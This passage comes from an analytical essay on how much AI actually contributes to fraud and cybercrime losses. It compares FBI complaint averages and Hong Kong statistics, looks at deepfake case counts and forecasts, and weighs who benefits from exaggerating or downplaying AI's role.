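Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, compared with more than $8 billion for investment fraud as a whole. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but it doesn't, because the gap would look the same if most of these scams had involved no AI.

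The FBI's tables also allow a rough version of the comparison Chainalysis didn't make. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But AI-related complaints include a large share of investment frauds, which cause large losses with or without AI.

| Type of complaint | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
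|---|---|---|
| Any crime | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $40,100 | $30,400 |

Within investment fraud, the AI-related complaints involved losses about 22% larger than average, so most of the apparent doubling disappears. Within romance fraud, they involved smaller losses than average. These averages don't measure AI's effect, because they depend on which complainants thought to mention AI.

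### What national totals can show

Total fraud losses are an even poorer guide to AI's effect on fraud. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025. The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* reports that fraud losses there fell by 11.3% in the same year, although criminals there had access to much the same AI. Policing, public warnings and victims' willingness to report a crime can all change the total.

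A single large case can noticeably raise total fraud losses. The South China Morning Post reports that a police insider partly attributed higher online fraud losses in early 2024 to two deepfake cases, the Arup fraud and a smaller one, which together were worth HK$204 million. That equals about 13% of Hong Kong's online fraud losses in the same five months of 2023. Total losses alone don't show whether the money was lost to deepfakes or to forged invoices.

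People also tend to cite AI as an explanation only when losses rise. Kong, in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses*, reports that technology crime losses rose by 18% in the first seven months of 2025 and links this to criminals using AI to find wealthy targets. Losses fell by 17.1% in the first five months of 2026, when criminals could use better AI, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026).

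Hong Kong police recorded three deepfake cases between the start of 2023 and May 2024, according to a June 2024 answer to a legislator's question. The legislator had cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold increase in deepfake scams in a year. When counts are this small, one extra case can produce a large percentage increase.

From January to May 2026, Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake-related scams among 11,565 technology crimes, but victims who never suspected a deepfake are unlikely to have reported one. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, the police also have no figure for blackmail involving AI, because AI is a tool and not a category of crime.

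Forecasts are much higher than any of these counts. The University of Hawaii–West Oahu analysis repeats a projection of $40 billion in losses to AI fraud by 2027, nearly twice the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025. No published count comes close to that figure, though it isn't impossible, because many victims never report their losses.

### Who gains from exaggerating or playing down AI

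Security companies have the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Burns Koven's testimony promotes Alterya, Chainalysis's AI product for preventing fraud. The 80% paper urges executives to adopt AI to manage cyber risk, and half its authors worked for a security company. This doesn't make any of the findings false, but a company is less likely to carefully check a figure that helps it sell something.

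Sellers of criminal chatbots profit when buyers believe they have a special model, and press coverage of WormGPT gave later sellers a famous name to reuse. An AI company's report on dangerous hackers can advertise the power of its model. Police forces can use a new threat to justify new spending. Hong Kong's police helped set up a deepfake detection laboratory in May 2026, in a period when they recorded no deepfake scams, though it may still have been wise to prepare.

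Victims may also prefer to describe their attackers as sophisticated, because losing $25 million to advanced technology sounds less careless than losing it to an email and a recording. Arup's Greig, however, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said that people have always tried to deceive each other for gain.

Others benefit when people take the threat less seriously. An AI company that wants to release a model or avoid regulation would like misuse of its models to look minor, and so would a bank that might have to refund customers. Criminals may also want less attention, as the makers of WormGPT did.

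Critics of the AI industry can benefit from a high crime figure, which makes the technology look dangerous, and also from a discredited one, which makes it look overrated. Security experts can build a reputation by debunking hype, and may then be slow to notice when some of it comes true.

### Claims that sceptics dismissed too soon

Beaumont had good reasons to criticize the 80% paper, but he also wrote in 2025 that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" (Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). He pointed out that attackers were still getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is strong evidence about how attacks begin, but it doesn't show who or what wrote the ransomware.

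There was already a counterexample by then. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware in an August 2025 report. Md Raz, the lead author of the NYU prototype behind the PromptLock false alarm, also warned in 2025 that real attackers were probably already building similar tools. In 2026, AI agents largely carried out the JadePuffer attack.

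Claims about AI and new software flaws became credible just as quickly. The Cambridge forum study found no convincing case up to the end of 2025, but after Google's zero-day report in May 2026, nobody could safely cite it as proof that criminals couldn't use AI this way.

Practical advice can go out of date in the same way. In June 2024, the Hong Kong government said that deepfake technology was "not infallible" and suggested asking a caller to turn their head and watching for anything abnormal. In a test of Haotian's software that 404 Media published in May 2026, only some movements still spoiled the fake face, so a victim who asked for a different movement might have concluded that the face was real.
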